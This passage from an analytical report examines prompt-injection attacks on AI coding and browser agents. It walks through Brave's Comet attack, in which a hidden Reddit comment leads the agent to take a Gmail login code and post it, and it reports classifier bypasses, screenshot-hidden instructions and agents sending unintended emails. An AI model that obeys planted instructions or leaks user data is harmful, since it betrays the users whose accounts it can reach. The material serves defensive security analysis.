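The strongest evidence against Rehberger's position comes from Anthropic, which in August 2026 made auto mode the default in Claude Code for most individual and team plans. Auto mode is a model-side defence, the kind Rehberger had warned makers not to depend on. It replaces most permission prompts with a second model, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. Separate checks scan web pages, files and tool results for planted instructions and warn the agent about them. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

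Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment in which 1,053 paid testers refused 13.6% of dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. Auto mode stopped 800 commands that the testers approved, while the testers stopped only six that auto mode allowed. Having a person review the commands that auto mode allowed would therefore have raised the share of blocked commands by about half a percentage point. The testers also became less careful over a session, refusing about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after fifty or more prompts.

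The testers worked in a practice environment, where a wrong approval had no consequences for them, so developers protecting their own machines may do better. Anthropic also reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes, and takes this as a sign that users approve commands out of habit. This is weaker evidence than the decline over a session, since most commands are harmless and people reject plans for many reasons besides danger.

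These results count against one of Rehberger's 2025 remedies more than the other. Taking four commands off Claude Code's allowlist let users refuse them, but it also added to the approval prompts that wear people down. Stopping Copilot from editing its own permissions is worthwhile whether a person or a classifier reviews its actions, because neither review helps if the agent can switch it off.

### What zero successes can show

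Anthropic also commissioned the company Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection. The testers prepared 72 scenarios in which a successful attack would cause harm such as data theft or financial fraud, and ran each one ten times. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. In July, before the results came out, Anthropic's Cat Wu had told Willison that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack" (Willison, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, 2026).

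Zero successes do not mean a zero success rate. If every attempt has the same independent chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper 95% bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With n = 720, the bound is about 0.4%. But an attack that fails once will probably fail again in the same scenario, so ten runs of one scenario are much less informative than runs of ten different ones. If the repeats add no information, n is 72 and the bound rises to about 4%. At that rate, an attacker who tried fifty different scenarios would probably succeed at least once. The real rate may be far lower, but this test can't show that.

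It also cannot show how much the classifier contributed. With auto mode off and no other safeguards, the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was already 0.09%, which left the classifier almost nothing to stop. If that average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts. The results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol give a better idea of what a reviewing model can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% with OpenAI's automatic reviewer, which OpenAI has since updated.

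Both bounds also apply only to attacks like those in the test. Trajectory Labs had optimised its attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, which was not among the models tested. An adaptive attacker would optimise attacks against the model and classifier in use. Nasr and colleagues' 2025 results show how much this can matter, although they cover older defences and are not an estimate for auto mode.

A newer test came closer to an adaptive attack. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted harmful actions into records of real coding sessions, looking for ones the classifier would miss. Anthropic used some of the successful attacks to strengthen the classifier, and Apollo tested it again on others that Anthropic had never seen. Across both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to the unfamiliar attacks, but an attacker who studied the improved classifier before trying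 again might do better than 7%.

At the Black Hat security conference in August 2026, a team showed that attackers could use injection to steal credentials from the automated workflows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI ran for their own projects on GitHub. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026) adds that other organisations could also be exposed, because the makers shipped similar default settings to customers.

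### Limits that do not depend on a reviewer

Later in August 2026 Rehberger published an attack on auto mode that he said worked 80% of the time, according to Willison (2026), in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode*. Willison later agreed with a reader that the attack was not prompt injection in the usual sense, because Claude never followed planted instructions. The attack therefore does not contradict Trajectory Labs' result, but it does show that harmful code can get past a classifier that performs very well against injection.

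Rehberger advised running unattended agents in a sandbox, restricting their network access, monitoring them, and keeping credentials and personal folders out of their reach. Willison agreed that a sandbox was the only safe option for anyone who might attract an attacker. A few weeks earlier, Willison (2026) had pointed out that a project's ordinary set-up instructions could name a malicious software package, and said he could not see how any version of auto mode would catch it. The package would still run in a sandbox without secrets or an open network connection, but it would have little to steal and no way to send out what it found.

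Anthropic had said in its announcement that auto mode "does not eliminate risk", and recommended that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. In October, after Rehberger's attack, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

Sandboxes and network limits also fail when someone sets them up badly. One of Rehberger's August 2025 posts reported that ChatGPT Codex's suggested allowlist included a Microsoft domain on which anyone could rent a server. In OpenHands, the sandbox could not stop data from leaking through images, because the user's computer requested them from outside the sandbox. In June 2026, Microsoft disclosed that Claude Code's GitHub integration had kept secrets away from terminal commands but not from the agent's file-reading tool, which could read an API key until Anthropic blocked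 access to the relevant files.

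## Brave on Perplexity's Comet browser

A browser agent can reach every website where its user is logged in, which for many people includes their email and their bank, whereas the coding agents that Rehberger attacked could reach a developer's files and credentials. In 2025, Brave examined browser agents while building its own and found that text on one website could make the assistant in Perplexity's Comet browser read private data on another. Browsers have long prevented websites from reading each other's private data directly.

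### The same-origin policy

When someone logs in to a website, the site gives the browser a cookie, a small piece of data that the browser sends back with later requests to identify the user. Any page can run small programs called scripts. Without limits, a script on a malicious page could request the user's mailbox, and the browser would attach the cookie and give the script the reply. The same-origin policy stops the script from reading that reply, because a script from one origin can't read data from another unless the other site allows it. An origin is the combination of protocol, domain name and port in a web address. Browsers have worked this way since 1995, according to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026).

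The policy restricts scripts but not users, who can read a forum in one tab and email in another, and copy text between them. A browser agent can do the same, because it opens pages, reads them and types using the user's logins. If a planted instruction takes control of the agent, the attacker gains the access across sites that the policy denies to the attacker's own scripts. Chaikin and Sahib, in *Agentic Browser Security*, Brave's first post on Comet, called the policy "effectively useless" against such an attack.

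### From a Reddit comment to an account takeover

For the demonstration, Brave put instructions in a Reddit comment and hid them behind a spoiler tag, which covers text until a reader clicks it. A Comet user then opened the page and clicked the button to summarise it. Comet gave its model the page's text along with the request, and the model followed the hidden instructions.

The agent opened the user's Perplexity account page and copied the email address. It started a login with that address, which made Perplexity email a one-time code. It then opened Gmail, where the user was already logged in, read the code, and posted the address and code as a reply to the comment. The attacker could use them to take over the Perplexity account. The instructions and the stolen data were both posted on Reddit, so the attacker didn't need a website or server.

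Brave reported the flaw to Perplexity on 25 July 2025. Perplexity acknowledged it and released a fix on 27 July, but Brave found the next day that the fix was incomplete. On 11 August Brave gave Perplexity a week's notice of publication. The flaw appeared to be patched when Brave tested it again on 13 August. Brave published on 20 August, 26 days after its first report, though 90 days is customary. Tests after publication showed that Perplexity still had not fully stopped this kind of attack, and Brave reported it again.

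Perplexity had hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for such flaws before Comet's launch. In April 2025, the firm's testers built several attacks that sent a user's Gmail messages to an outside server when the user asked for a summary of a web page. Perplexity's security lead, Kyle Polley, is quoted in Trail of Bits' *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (2026) as saying the audit helped the company "identify and close these gaps before launch". Brave's attack also began with a request for a summary and read Gmail. Perplexity may have closed the gaps that Trail of Bits found, but others remained.

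One of the planted messages in the audit contained accidental spelling mistakes. When the testers corrected them, the agent recognised the message as fraudulent and ignored it. An agent that resists one version of an attack may therefore still obey another that differs by a few letters.

In October, Chaikin and Sahib's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* described a second way to attack Comet. Comet users could take a screenshot of a page and ask about it. Brave hid instructions in an image as faint blue text on a yellow background, and Comet extracted the text and passed it to the model with the user's question. A filter that checked only the page's ordinary text would have missed the hidden instructions.

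The same post covered Fellou, another AI browser, which resisted hidden instructions to some extent but followed visible ones. The user only had to ask the assistant to open the attacker's page, not summarize it, because Fellou then sent the page's content to its model. Brave found this flaw on 20 August and the screenshot flaw on 1 October, and published both on 21 October. Its timelines list no fix from either company.

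By then Brave had also found an injection flaw in Opera's Neon browser, but it withheld the details for a time at Opera's request. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that Brave published attacks on Mozilla Tabstack and Cotypist in June 2026. Tabstack runs browsing agents in the cloud, while Cotypist is a writing aid that runs entirely on the user's Mac. Running a model locally keeps data away from a cloud provider, but the model can still read planted text.

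### Brave's four proposals

Brave asked browser makers to *separate the user's instructions from page content* and always treat the content as untrusted. Ordinary software can label the two, since the browser knows which text came from the page. But the model still has to follow the labels, and Ye and colleagues later showed that models often rely on a passage's style instead. Brave acknowledged part of this problem, writing that once a model has read both kinds of text, the browser must treat the model's output as potentially unsafe.

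Brave also wanted an independent *check of each action against the user's request*. Summarising a Reddit page doesn't require opening Gmail, so a good check would have stopped the demonstrated attack. Software can ensure that no action skips the check. But because requests are in ordinary language, deciding whether an action fits one will usually take another model, which can also make mistakes.

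*Confirmation of sensitive steps* depends on the user. For example, Brave said the browser should always ask the user just before sending an email. Software can enforce this for a fixed list of actions, but Brave wrote that "the model should require explicit user interaction", which could let a model following injected instructions decide when to ask. Once asked, the user must notice the problem and refuse, and Anthropic's paid testers refused few dangerous commands. A Comet user who had asked only for a summary would at least have had an obvious reason to suspect a login.

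Only the last proposal, to *isolate agentic browsing from ordinary browsing*, can work entirely outside the model. Brave wanted agents to have minimal permissions and browsers to keep users from entering agent mode by accident. If the browser gives the agent a separate profile without the user's cookies, the Reddit attack fails at its first step, because the agent can't open the user's account page. But the agent also can't answer the user's email or order from the user's usual shop. The user can log in to those sites inside the separate profile, but an injected agent could then misuse those accounts or steal data from them.

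### Brave's own agent

Brave found the flaw while comparing Comet with its plans for Leo, the assistant in its own browser. Brave had a commercial reason to show that a rival was unsafe, but Perplexity acknowledged the flaw and Trail of Bits had independently found similar ones. *Agentic Browser Security* (Willison, 2025), a comment on Brave's post, said that Brave would face the same problem. Willison wrote that nobody had demonstrated a convincing way for a model to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted content, and he expected that no agentic browser extension could be built safely.

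Sahib, who leads privacy at Brave, answered similar criticism in the Hacker News discussion *Comet AI browser can get prompt injected from any site*. Sahib called the proposals "necessary, not sufficient" and said they would have prevented this simple attack. Sahib considered isolation the most important of them, and said the hard part was keeping an isolated agent useful. Sahib also argued that a measure that catches 90% of easy attacks is worth having if it is not the only one. Elsewhere in the discussion, someone argued that probabilities mean little when an attacker chooses the input. That is a good objection to checks that rely on a model, because an attacker will look for the cases they miss. It does not apply to isolation, since an agent without a Gmail login can't read the user's Gmail however the attack is worded.

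Brave released its agent in a test version of the browser in December 2025, as Privacy Guides' *Brave adds experimental agentic AI browsing feature* (2025) reported. By May 2026 it was available in all release channels, but users still had to turn on an experimental setting. The agent runs in a new profile with its own cookies and logins. It can't open the browser's settings, unencrypted pages or sites that the Safe Browsing service lists as dangerous. A second model compares the agent's planned actions with the user's request. This model does not receive the web pages directly, but Brave warns that planted text can still deceive it by shaping the first model's output.

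The product handles confirmations differently from the August proposal. Brave decided against asking permission for each site, because repeated prompts teach people to ignore warnings. It asks only about actions that its models flag as risky. This should reduce needless prompts, but an attack that gets past the checker can avoid the prompt too. Brave says its safeguards do not eliminate the risk, and it doubled its rewards for reports of flaws in the feature. Its announcement gives no attack success rate.

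### Google, OpenAI and Perplexity

Google came closest to extending the same-origin policy to agents. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design in which each task has a list of relevant origins. The agent can read all of them but can click and type on only some. Gmail would not belong on the list for summarising a Reddit page. The browser enforces the list, but a model helps decide what goes on it. That model doesn't see the web pages, so planted text can't reach it directly. A task that involves both a mailbox and a public site would still need both on the list. Google's first version was simpler, with a single list of origins where the agent could both read and act.

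Some of Chrome's other limits don't depend on a model's judgement. Chrome restricts the web addresses the model composes to known public ones, which makes it harder to hide stolen data in an address. It also asks the user before the agent opens any site on a fixed list of sensitive sites, such as banking sites. Google offers up to $20,000 to researchers who break through these boundaries, but Parker gives no attack success rate.

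OpenAI's Atlas browser launched in October 2025 with a "logged out mode" and a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users attentive on sensitive sites, according to Fortune (2025). Sahib says in *Prompt injections in agentic browsers* that OpenAI adopted several of Brave's recommendations. Logged-out mode provides much of the protection Brave wanted from isolation, but only if the user chooses it.

In December, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) described how the company trained a model to attack the browser's agent. The attacking model tried each draft attack in a simulation, received the agent's reasoning and actions, and revised the draft. One attack planted an email in a user's inbox. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. OpenAI then trained the Atlas agent against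 the attacks it had found. Testing with this model is demanding because outside attackers can't see the agent's reasoning, but OpenAI did not publish success rates from before and after the training. The company wrote that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

Perplexity added approval prompts for logins and purchases in November 2025, according to ICAI's *Perplexity Introduces Enhanced Controls and Safeguards for Comet Assistant*. In the Reddit attack, such a prompt would have given the user a chance to stop the agent before it requested the code. In December, Perplexity introduced BrowseSafe, a model that scans web pages for planted instructions. The Decoder reports a 91% detection rate, but that figure is an F1 score, which accounts for both missed attacks and false alarms, on a set of realistic pages that Perplexity built. It doesn't measure how often an attack on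 Comet succeeds with the other safeguards in place.

In late January and early February 2026, University of Washington researchers tested seven agentic browsers. Darinor reports that in four of them, text on one page could make the agent read data from another site. In June, the security company LayerX got several AI browsers, including Atlas and Comet, to leak credentials (Mascellino, 2026, *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials*).

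### Anthropic's attack success rates

Anthropic, whose Claude agent can work in Chrome through an extension, publishes more detailed figures. Its browser test uses 129 web environments that it kept out of the models' training, and an attacker that adapts its attempts, according to *Anthropic Published a 31.5% Hijack Rate*. In November 2025 Anthropic described the attacker it then used as one that tried and combined many techniques already known to work. The July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, gives these attack success rates without additional safeguards:

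| Model | With extended thinking | Without extended thinking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 17.8% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | Not given |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.70% | 4.30% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 1.01% |

Training evidently made a large difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. Extended thinking, in which a model reasons at length before it acts, did not reliably help, and Opus 4.8 was much easier to hijack with it turned on. Results from one kind of task are a poor guide to results from another. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test with thinking on, attackers succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts, far less often than in the browser.

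With Anthropic's safeguards on, the browser rate fell to 0.5% for Opus 4.8 and to zero for Opus 5. The zero holds only with auto mode on, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. Auto mode is a model-side defence, so the lowest published rate for a browser agent comes from a kind of protection that Brave considered insufficient by itself.

Zero successes in 129 scenarios are compatible with a real rate of up to about 2.3%, by the same 95% bound as for Trajectory Labs' test, and that bound applies only to similar attacks. The table's 3.70% for Opus 5 can't be a share of the 129 scenarios, because that would be 4.8 scenarios, not a whole number. It is probably a share of individual attempts. If so, an attacker who can keep trying may succeed in a larger share of scenarios. One of the four teams that Constantin counted in July 2026 broke Claude for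 Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension.

Comparing makers is still difficult because Google, OpenAI, Perplexity and Brave did not give comparable figures when they described their defences. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models from many providers and reports successful attacks on leading models from each, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. But it tests them on office tasks such as analysing a bond portfolio, not as browser agents, and PromptArmor sells security services.

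Willison's view has changed somewhat since his comment on Comet. In June 2026 he wrote that training appeared to make injection much harder, but he still advised against deploying any system in which a successful attack could do irreversible damage (Willison, 2026).

### Advice from government agencies

In a post on prompt injection that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C compares an injected model to a "confused deputy", a program that someone with little authority tricks into using its greater authority on their behalf. Comet's agent fits the description because it could open the user's Gmail, while someone posting a Reddit comment could not. Developers can usually fix a confused deputy in ordinary software, but David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

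David C therefore advises developers to assume that an attacker could directly use any tool the model can call, and to limit those tools with architectural defences. Developers should also log what the agent does, because attackers often need several attempts, and failed tool calls may reveal them early. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, a language model may be the wrong choice for the system. This advice closely matches Rehberger's but is not fully independent of his work, since David C thanks him for discussions about the post.

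On 1 May 2026, cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States issued *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*, the first guidance on agents from the five countries, which share intelligence as the Five Eyes. Mayer Brown's *Multi Agency Guidance on Securing Agentic AI Systems* (2026) counts more than 100 recommendations in the 30-page guidance. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks and never to give them broad or unrestricted access to sensitive data or critical systems, according to PAI Platform's *Five Eyes Agencies Issue Joint Guidance on Careful Adoption of Agentic AI* (2026). They also put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains", as quoted in AutoKaam's *Five Eyes Guts Agentic Rollouts, Bleeds the Productivity Pitch*.

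An agent that compares prices from an empty browser profile would fit this advice, but an agent logged in to company email and payment systems through an employee's everyday browser would not, even if attacks on it rarely succeeded. The employee can't take back a confidential email once the agent has sent it, and may not be able to reverse a payment.
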